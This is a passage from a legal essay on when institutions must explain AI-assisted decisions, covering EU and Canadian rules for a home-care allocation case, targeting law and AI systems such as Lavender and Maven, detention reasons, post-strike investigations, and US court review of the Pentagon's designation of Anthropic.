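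Article 86 may have little practical effect for some time. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a council could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The woman could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which has not been postponed.

The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle for her. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin from the Act, unless their design later changes significantly. Even unchanged systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. On a literal reading, a council that installed its model in 2026 and left it unchanged could refuse Article 86 requests until then. A court might reject that reading because it would delay for years a right that the legislators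 chose not to postpone.

People also need to know that a system was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell them, but it is one of the postponed provisions.

### Canada's Directive

Canada requires federal departments to explain automated decisions without waiting for a request. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The Directive covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so it applies even when an official signs the decision.

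Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter safeguards, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The fullest explanation covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it. It includes both an account of the software and ordinary reasons for the decision, which European law mostly covers in separate rules.

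The Directive's weakness is enforcement. It is an administrative instruction to federal departments, not a statute, so it does not give an applicant the kind of free-standing legal right that the GDPR does. It also would not cover Case A if it arose in Canada, because the provinces run most home care.

### Case A with two different officers

Suppose the council is in an EU country. One officer reads the therapist's assessment, calls the woman about her bad days, and often changes the model's figures. Another has approved all 300 of the model's recommendations this year unchanged.

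| Source of the duty | Officer who weighs the recommendation | Officer who always follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty to give reasons | Why 25 hours meet her needs | The same |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Probably no explanation of the model's logic | A ban unless an exception applies; if one does, the procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86, once effective | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | The same, so far as the GDPR does not already provide it |
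| Canada's Directive, if it applied | The model's role, data, criteria and output, plus a justification | The same, and at levels III and IV a possible breach of the rule that a human must decide |

In the first officer's case, the woman probably cannot use Article 22. She can still use the general right of access in Article 15 to obtain her personal data, including the care worker's note. In *Dun & Bradstreet* the CJEU treated the agency's profile of CK as data that CK could obtain, and the same reasoning should cover the model's recommendation. The recommendation may be more useful to her than an account of the model, because if it was 25 hours and the officer's own notes supported 32, she can ask about the difference.

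An explanation under Article 86 would add that the council used a model, that the model proposed 25 hours, and that an officer then compared the proposal with the therapist's assessment. An ordinary decision letter can omit these facts.

With the second officer, the woman can argue that the recommendation was the decision. The council would then need a national law authorising automated decisions about care, with safeguards that include at least human intervention and a chance for her to give her views and challenge the result. Because the model used her health records, Article 22(4) of the GDPR would also require her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Without these, the decision would be unlawful even if the council's letter explained it well enough to meet the duty to give reasons.

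But none of these European explanation rights requires the council to answer her point about good and bad days. If the council truthfully explains that the model gave little weight to her own account, it has met the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and she must rely on the law on giving reasons to argue that her account deserved more weight. An explanation on request may also come too late for an objection, because the GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to reply, and a month is also the usual time limit for objecting to an administrative decision in Germany.

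She also has to find out which of the two officers handled her case. Both could send her the same letter, and the second officer's 300 approvals are recorded in other people's files, which her right of access does not cover. Even that record would not prove which kind of officer she had, because a careful officer might also agree with a good model nearly every time. In *SCHUFA*, the German court had already found that banks almost always followed a low score. The woman would need a court or a regulator to obtain the equivalent figures from the council.

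## Targeting law and rules of engagement: justifying an attack before it happens

The law of armed conflict contains no general duty to give reasons to the people attacked. The commander in Case B need not explain the strike to the warehouse's owner, the clinic or the enemy government, before or after it. The closest duty is to warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it, and the warning can be just an instruction to leave.

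The law requires attackers to have grounds for an attack and to check those grounds before attacking. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and most other NATO members have ratified it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Many of its rules still bind all states as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is probably one of these rules, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

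### What an attacker must do first

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Under Article 52, a building qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

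The planners must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If they could gain a similar advantage by attacking any one of several targets, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

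Feasible precautions are the practicable steps that the law requires to spare civilians. As Wolf explains, feasibility depends on both military and humanitarian considerations, so delay, extra staff and risk to the attacker's own troops all count, along with the number of civilians a precaution would probably save. If officers spend twice as long on each file, the same staff will get through half as many. A stricter standard of proof will also let more real targets escape. These burdens can excuse a commander who skips a slow check during a firefight, but they are a poor excuse in Case B, where nobody is firing and another drone flight would add little to them.

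Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders at the appropriate level, but it does not require a lawyer to approve each attack. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, and to prevent and report breaches. An honest mistake is not necessarily a breach. But if a commander learns that a system keeps mistaking ambulances for military lorries, and the staff go on trusting it, the staff are probably no longer doing everything feasible to verify targets, and the commander must intervene.

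None of these articles requires a written record. Armed forces keep written justifications mainly because targeting involves many people, who need to know what the others have checked.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what the commander knew or should have known at the time. Lawyers trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected the Red Army to pursue him, so he had his troops remove the population of Finnmark and destroy their houses. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had not been necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". It convicted him of other crimes.

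The tribunal protected a commander who made an honest error of judgement after considering all the factors and possibilities. Later courts have put more weight on whether the judgement was reasonable. In *Galić* (2003), which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who sincerely believed a model's rationale but never looked at the drone footage behind it could still fail this test.

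It is unsettled how much a reasonable commander must know about the model itself. Intelligence staff already grade human informants by how reliable they have been, and a commander would want to know if the only source for a strike had often been wrong. A model's record of errors seems just as relevant. If nobody has measured how often the model is wrong, a careful commander would give its output less weight and look for other evidence.

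### Where staff write the justification down

Large armed forces divide the work among several offices. Some of this work follows from treaty law, some from national policy, and some from the orders for a particular operation. The policy column below describes American practice.

| Step | Treaty law | National policy | Orders for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination and validation | The target must be a military objective, and attackers must do everything feasible to verify it | Staff build a file on the target and check it against the law and the commander's aims | Which groups count as hostile, and what counts as positive identification |
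| Collateral-damage estimate | Attackers must minimise civilian harm and must not cause excessive harm | A standard method for estimating damage | The expected number of civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must decide |
| Legal review | Legal advisers must be available when necessary | A directive requires legal advisers at all levels of command | Which attacks a lawyer must review |
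| Approval | The duties fall on whoever plans or decides the attack | Procedures for planned and urgent targets | Who may approve each kind of target |
| Request for wider rules of engagement | No order can make an unlawful attack lawful | Standing rules let commanders ask for more authority | The superior's answer, which is itself an order |

Validation can go wrong in classification or in identification, which armies used to be able to treat as one problem. Classification means deciding whether a person or object belongs to a class that the force may attack, such as the members of an armed group. Identification means deciding whether the person in this house is the one on the list. A soldier who meets a fighter face to face usually has to make only one of these decisions. Wolf points out that both are needed when software classifies people from data and a force then has to find them, and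 that current procedures do not separate the two. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was an error of identification, since the attackers mistook the embassy for another building and had not decided that an embassy was a lawful target.

Staff next estimate collateral damage. In the American method, they ask whether they have identified the target, whether any civilian or protected building is within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or angle would spare it. If neither would, they estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. They then ask whether the harm would be excessive and whether a more senior officer should decide. The estimate alone does not establish proportionality, because someone still has to weigh it against the military advantage.

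The lawyer reads the file and advises the commander, who can reject the advice. Lawyers rarely collect their own evidence, so if a model has summarised the intelligence incorrectly, the lawyer may give sound legal advice based on wrong facts. The approving officer then relies on the same file, but takes on the duties in Article 57 and cannot delegate them to the staff.

An AI-written rationale can enter at any of these steps, and the same sentence may serve different purposes at each. When a target is nominated, "The building is a weapons store" is a hypothesis. By the time the approving officer reads it, several people have handled it, and it can look like a finding even if none of them tested it.

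### Asking for wider rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and how military units may use force. Governments often make them stricter than the law to protect civilians, reassure allies or avoid a wider war. A lawful attack can therefore still breach orders.

Suppose the orders in Case B forbid any strike within 100 metres of a medical building. The clinic is 60 metres from the warehouse, so the commander has to ask a superior for an exception. In the request, the commander normally identifies the rule, describes the situation, explains why the existing authority is too narrow and proposes how to use the wider authority. In a NATO operation, the request can go as far as the North Atlantic Council, where the member states decide by consensus.

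This step resembles a civil duty to give reasons more than the others do, because someone with the power to refuse reads the justification before the attack. But the resemblance is limited, because the superior wants to win the same war as the person seeking approval, may see the same screens, and hears from no lawyer for the clinic.

A model could improve a request by listing the alternatives to a strike and answering the concerns behind the rule. It could also draft a request that is too broad. For example, the request might describe a growing threat from weapons stores near medical buildings and propose reducing the limit to 50 metres. A superior who agreed would loosen the rule for every later warehouse because of a single case. To test a general request, a superior could ask how often the current limit has prevented a lawful and necessary attack, and what happened as a result. The superior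 might instead approve only this strike, with a small weapon, at an hour when the clinic is empty, and let the permission expire the next day.

### Lavender

Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza is the best-known example of weak verification, although the facts are disputed. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published an account by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An officer then checked only that the person was male, because there were no known female operatives. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a listed man arrived home so that the military could attack him there.

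The unnamed officers also said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a target. If the first two figures were right, Lavender would have marked up to about 3,700 people wrongly. The check on sex would have caught only the women among them. It could not have detected other errors the officers described, such as marking a man who had the same name as an operative or used a phone that had once been an operative's.

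The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Wolf takes no position on which account is true and uses the reported version as an example. Under the military's account, Lavender's output would be only a lead, and the justification for an attack would depend on the later examination, about which outsiders have little evidence. If the officers' account is right, it is hard to see how a brief check of a person's sex could count as doing everything feasible to verify a target, at least when the force could have kept watching that person.

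### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States has been more open about the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before it. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video with yellow boxes. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

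Some of this comes from named officials. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military now used one system to go from identifying a target to acting on it, instead of the eight or nine it had needed before. The Pentagon has also shown the targeting process in public demonstrations. Other claims come from anonymous sources. CSIS cites an unnamed official's estimate, reported in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models have made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

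The Guardian reports that the system assesses the legal grounds for a strike. This claim is the most relevant to giving reasons, but it has the weakest support. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities from unpublished Palantir documents, and legal assessment of strikes is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, so it does not refute the Guardian. The documents also describe a library of policies, run by a language model, that helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. Even a good legal function could not replace the human advisers whom Article 82 presupposes, though it might help them.

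CSIS adds that human analysts remain responsible for validating the system's labels. Validating a label is a much smaller task than validating a target, because an analyst can confirm that the yellow box contains a lorry without knowing who owns it or what it carries.

The models behind the software may also change. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions during the war, but the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When CSIS published its explainer, it was unclear which model would join or replace Claude. A new model could write different rationales from the same intelligence, so tests of the old model would be weak evidence of how the new one performs.

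### How much time 1,000 targets leaves

The time per target is the number of teams multiplied by the minutes each team worked, divided by the number of targets. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds per target, which is correct only if one team reviewed all the targets, one after another, on the day itself.

| Assumption | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| One team reviews all 1,000 within the 24 hours | 1.4 minutes |
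| 10 teams do so in parallel | 14 minutes |
| 50 teams do so in parallel | 72 minutes |
| 10 teams review only 200 new targets that day, having finished 800 earlier | 72 minutes for each new target |
| 10 teams review all 1,000 over the previous 30 days, working 12 hours a day | 3.6 hours |

The last two rows are realistic for the opening day of a war, since planners usually prepare many of the first targets in advance. But a building can change use after staff close its file, as may have happened before the strike on a school in Minab. Article 57 requires attackers to verify what the target is now, so someone needs to recheck old files.

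Parallel teams also do not give more time to a single officer who must approve every target. If one commander approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, that officer had about 86 seconds for each, without sleep. Ten officers dividing the targets equally would have had about 14 minutes for each. The United States has not published how many teams or approving officers it used, or what share of the targets it had planned beforehand, so the total alone cannot prove that the review was careless.

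### Whether AI advisors improve precautions

The argument in favour is that software could give targeting staff more time to check targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it, which is 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software halved the assembly work, it would free nearly five hours for checking targets. Cukor's figures are rough and he is not a neutral source, but drones in Iraq and Afghanistan did record more video than analysts could watch.

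Software can also put the positions of civilians on the same map as the targets, and compare every nomination with a list of protected sites without getting tired. Wolf argues that AI makes some precautions possible that do not depend on the person at the screen. A force can choose which features count as signs of a target, raise the score required before the software proposes one, or decide not to use software for a given class of target. A human analyst's private sense of what looks suspicious is much harder to adjust. If a force has a tool that improves verification with little extra effort, the duty to do everything feasible may require it to use the tool.

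The opposing argument is that commanders will use the time saved on more targets. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and it does not report how often the system identified targets correctly. Using a single program also removes some of the delays in which someone in another office might have asked a question. Experiments on over-reliance have also found that people often follow wrong advice from a machine.

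Less obviously, several reviewers who rely on the same AI summary may catch no more errors than one would. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each miss a certain kind of error one time in five, and they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in 125. But if they all read the same AI summary, and it omits the fact that would have alerted them, they will all miss the error, even though the file will list three reviewers.

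The published figures support the worry about volume more than the hope for better checking, since Maven's clearest effect so far is a tenfold increase in targets. However, commanders could choose to use the same software to examine fewer targets more thoroughly.

### What the commander in Case B still has to find out

The night-time lorries, the long crates and the call about a delivery are all evidence about whether the building is a weapons store. The model's rationale contains nothing about what an attack would achieve or whom it would hurt.

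| What the commander needs to know | What the rationale provides | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Do the crates hold weapons? | Three indirect signs | The original images and the full recording of the call |
| Are they still there? | Nothing | A new drone flight |
| How often has the model been wrong about similar buildings? | Nothing | Earlier nominations that staff checked |
| What would destroying the store achieve? | Nothing | Intelligence on who would use the weapons, and when |
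| Who is in the clinic, and at what hours? | Nothing | Surveillance, health organisations, the list of protected sites |
| What would an explosion do at 60 metres? | Nothing | Weapons specialists |
| Is there a safer way to gain the same advantage? | Nothing | Other weapons and times, or an attack on the lorries elsewhere |

Even on the first question, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The drone images and the vehicle tracks record the same lorries, so they are closer to one source than two. Drivers in a war zone may travel at night just to avoid aircraft, and stretchers and oxygen cylinders could also arrive in long crates. The commander would want to know how many ordinary warehouses in the area show the same pattern. The caller mentioned a delivery, but it is unclear what was being delivered. Someone who speaks the language should listen to the recording, because a translation or summary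 may have made the remark sound more definite than it was.

If the model is right that the warehouse is full of ammunition, the clinic next door is in more danger, because even a small bomb may set the ammunition off. According to a publicly released version of the American estimation method, the method could not predict such secondary explosions, so a low estimate based on the bomb alone would be misleading. Better evidence that the warehouse holds explosives therefore strengthens the case that it is a lawful target, but also raises the expected harm to the clinic.

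Timing the attack is also difficult. A night attack would avoid the clinic's daytime visitors, but not the patients who sleep there. A warning would let the staff evacuate, but it would also let the enemy move the weapons. The commander might stop the lorries on an empty road instead, if that would gain a similar advantage.

Approving the attack on the rationale alone would probably breach Article 57, because the commander has hours to make these checks and most of them take little effort. The answer would change somewhat if fighters began shooting from the warehouse. Their fire would establish that the building was in military use and leave less time for the other questions, though the commander would still have to consider the clinic when choosing a weapon. Suppose instead that the commander makes the checks, finds good evidence of weapons, confirms that the clinic is empty and chooses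 a method that should leave it standing. If the crates turn out to have held drilling pipes, the attack was a mistake but probably not unlawful, on the same principle that protected Rendulic.

### The American defence bill

American commanders may soon have a statutory duty to keep some record of how AI selects targets. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to allow people to supervise and stop them, comply with the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The bill would also create a repository of failures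 and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A policy is easier to change than a statute, and a statute would limit what the new version could drop.

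It is less certain that the rules would cover an AI advisor like the one in Case B, which only recommends. Much of the Senate text comes from bills about weapons that select or attack targets themselves. The official title of one, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Kelly, refers to "autonomous weapon systems". But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's limits as applying to military AI as well as autonomous weapons. If the final definition includes advisory systems, the record in Case B would have to contain the images, tracks and calls that the model used, and some account of how it got from them to its recommendation about the warehouse. "Logic" could mean anything from the model's internal workings to the three sentences it wrote for the commander.

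The House bill is less demanding. According to Liang, the House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to the department. An attempt to bring the Senate committee's bill to the floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The full House passed its bill on 22 July, according to a trade association notice (ASA, *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that congressional leaders might release an agreed package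 that week. The Senate committee's rules on target records were therefore still only a proposal in early December.

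## Military decisions that must be explained to others: detention, investigations and court review

A person in military custody has a right to reasons, while the people at risk from an attack have no right to hear its justification. Investigators and judges can sometimes demand reasons too. They are more independent than the lawyers and senior officers who review a target before an attack, because they took no part in the decision.

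### Reasons for detention

Under Article 75(3) of Additional Protocol I, a force that arrests, detains or interns someone for actions related to an armed conflict must promptly tell that person why, in a language he or she understands. (Internment is detention for security reasons, without a criminal charge.) According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the people protected include fighters who do not qualify as prisoners of war. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it announced in 2011 that, out of a sense of legal obligation, it would apply Article 75 in wars between states. Human-rights law has a similar rule for arrests in general. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, officials must give the reasons at the time of the arrest.

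The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, requires that decisions to intern them be reviewed. If a state interns an enemy civilian on its own territory, Article 43 entitles her to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. In occupied territory, Article 78 allows internment only for imperative reasons of security, with a right of appeal and a review every six months if possible.

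Those articles apply to wars between states. *A Needle in a Haystack?* points out that the treaties contain no express legal basis for internment in wars against armed groups. *Legality and Limits of Security Detention in IHL* (2021) therefore derives the limits on detention in such wars from court practice, human-rights law and Red Cross policy documents.

The treaties do not specify how much detail a detainee must receive. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, as an enemy combatant. Its only evidence was a two-page declaration by a Pentagon adviser, who stated that Hamdi had joined a Taliban unit and surrendered with a rifle. The lower court had been willing to defer to the government (Schultz and Vile, *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*). Justice O'Connor's lead opinion instead required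 "notice of the factual basis for his classification" and a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

O'Connor did not require soldiers to follow this procedure at the moment of capture, and she allowed the government to rely on hearsay. She also allowed a tribunal to presume that the government's evidence is correct, provided the detainee has a real opportunity to disprove it.

### What a threat score would have to disclose

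Suppose an army occupying a town interns a shopkeeper because a model gives him a threat score of 91 out of 100. If the army tells him only the number, he does not know what he is supposed to have done. If it tells him he belongs to a hostile group, he can do little except deny it. But if it tells him his phone called a known bomb-maker 14 times in March, he can reply that he bought the phone second-hand in April, and produce the receipt. To meet the *Hamdi* standard, the army would have to disclose facts like this. It could keep its interception methods secret if the remaining details were specific enough for him to answer.

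The army might then want to leave the score out of the notice. That would be reasonable if officers would have interned him for the calls alone and the score had only drawn their attention to him. If they thought the calls were weak evidence and the score persuaded them, it was part of their reason, and he needs to know what it measures. A model might estimate whether he belongs to a group, how closely he is connected to its members, or how likely he is to attack someone. The difference matters in law. Participants in consultations held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) debated whether a force may intern people for membership alone or must show that each one is a threat.

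He also needs to know how often the model is wrong. In a town of 100,000 adults where 1 per cent belong to the armed group, a model that flags 90 per cent of members and 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 members and 1,980 other people. Fewer than a third of those flagged would be members. A board that knew only that the model caught 90 per cent of members could easily think the case against the shopkeeper was much stronger than it was.

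Article 75(3) also requires the army to release him once the circumstances that justified his detention have ended. If the model uses only old calls and contacts, his score will stay at 91 however much has changed, so a board that just reran the model at the six-monthly review would not be reconsidering his detention.

American courts have already decided how far to trust official summaries in some detention cases. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), a Yemeni detainee at Guantánamo Bay argued that an intelligence report had garbled what he told his interviewers. A divided appeals court held that judges should presume the official had recorded the detainee's words accurately, but not that those words were true. The presumption is based on the assumption that officials normally do their jobs properly. It is unclear whether it would cover a summary written by a model, and a court would have little reason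 to apply it unless somebody had measured the model's accuracy on similar interviews.

### Investigations after an attack

States must investigate credible allegations of war crimes. The Geneva Conventions oblige them to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest violations, and customary law extends the duty to other war crimes. States do not have to open a criminal investigation into every civilian death in war, because lawful attacks can kill civilians. Many armed forces first hold a quicker inquiry to find out whether a criminal investigation is necessary.

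Investigators reconstruct both what was at the site and what the attackers knew or could have found out. Weapon fragments, witnesses and satellite images help show what was there. To establish what the attackers knew, investigators need the target file, the messages and images available at the time, and the people who used them. Criminal responsibility usually depends on this knowledge, which is much harder for outsiders to establish than what was at the site.

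Israel's Supreme Court imposed a broader duty in 2006, in a case about the policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court neither banned the policy nor approved it in general. It treated the suspects as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The army must have well-founded information before attacking such a person, and must arrest him instead if it reasonably can. After an attack, there must be a thorough, independent investigation of how accurately the army identified him and of the circumstances. This duty applies even if nobody suspects a crime.

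The best-known investigation to follow the ruling concerned a 2002 strike in which Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and at least 13 civilians. A commission began work in 2008 and reported in 2011. It concluded that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and found no crime. A force that attacks hundreds of targets a day could not investigate each strike for three years, so software that speeds up targeting makes this duty harder to fulfil.

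In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered how thorough an investigation must be. In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed many civilians, among them Abdul Hanan's two young sons. German prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present. The Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the strike took place in Afghanistan, and that its investigation was adequate. It did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

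The colonel had his staff contact an informant at least seven times to check that no civilians were there. Prosecutors could compare his account with radio recordings and thermal images from the aircraft, which nobody could have altered to suit him. If he had relied on a model's assessment instead, investigators would have needed the exact text he saw. Asking the model seven times would also have been a poor check because, like the calls to the informant, it would have relied on a single source.

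### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

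The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the department delayed a related review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the public knows about them mainly through leaks.

In March, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Better evidence came in September, when Bloomberg cited officials involved in the internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts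 and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline overstates this, since the Pentagon has not published that conclusion and AI was one of four factors. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended the school site as a target.

The leaked account is compatible with several different errors, and investigators would look for different evidence of each.

| Possible error | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
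|---|---|
| An old file listed the site as military, and Maven repeated the entry | The entry's date and author, and the data Maven received |
| Maven misread a recent image of the school | The image, and the label Maven gave it |
| Maven produced only a lead, but staff treated it as a finding | What each person opened, and for how long |

Given the reports of outdated images, the old file is the most likely explanation, but an old file could also have misled analysts who had no AI. To find out whether Maven made a difference, investigators would need to know what checks the earlier procedure required and whether staff had skipped them. They could also use replay, running the same version of the model on the stored inputs and then again with a recent image in place of the old one. If the recommendation disappeared, the old image probably caused it. Replay is possible only if the military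 kept both the inputs and the model.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but this does not answer the criticism, because staff can make the final decision themselves and still rely too heavily on a system.

US Central Command, which ran the operation, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could identify a school that an analyst missed, provided the checking system has newer images than the system that proposed the target.

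### What American courts will review

The families in Minab have little prospect of obtaining the Pentagon's reasons through an American court. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts wartime operations in the field, military authority in occupied territory, courts-martial and military commissions. Courts also have other grounds for refusing such cases. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In *El-Shifa* (2010), the full federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide whether the justification was true, holding that the Constitution leaves such questions to the elected branches.

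The Act's exclusion leaves some Pentagon decisions open to court review. If a board in Washington refuses to correct a veteran's service record, a court can review its reasons under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, although judges defer to the board on military matters.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's military use, and two courts that reviewed the designation reached opposite results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that he was directing his department to make the designation. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes.

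In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found the designation arbitrary and capricious, as well as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. He repeated the statutory wording and sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. A language model could have written that discussion in minutes, but it would not have shown that Hegseth considered any alternative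 before he announced the designation.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on 25 September by two to one. The majority gave the department more deference and held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the Act covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions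 openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. The California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided against the company. The two courts applied different statutes, so their results are a poor measure of how much explanation courts now expect from the Pentagon. Still, both examined the government's evidence, which the court in *El-Shifa* would not do.

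### Whether secret reasons restrain anyone

Most targeting decisions will never come before a judge. Deeks argues that secret reasons are better than none, and she wants officials to write them regularly for classified decisions. She knows the process from having advised the State Department's legal office and the US embassy in Baghdad, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. Officials sometimes do write secret reasons. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, senior government lawyers wrote secret memoranda on its legality, partly to have their explanation ready if the raid went badly.

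But nobody on the other side can test such reasons. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote long, secret opinions that approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. Having to set out their reasons did not stop the lawyers, but it helped to get the opinions corrected later. Jack Goldsmith, who took over their office in 2003, could read the opinions and see how weak the reasoning was, and he withdrew the main one in 2004, after it had leaked. Deeks's argument still holds after this example, but only as a claim that giving reasons helps to correct mistakes slowly, which is of little use to someone already dead or in custody.

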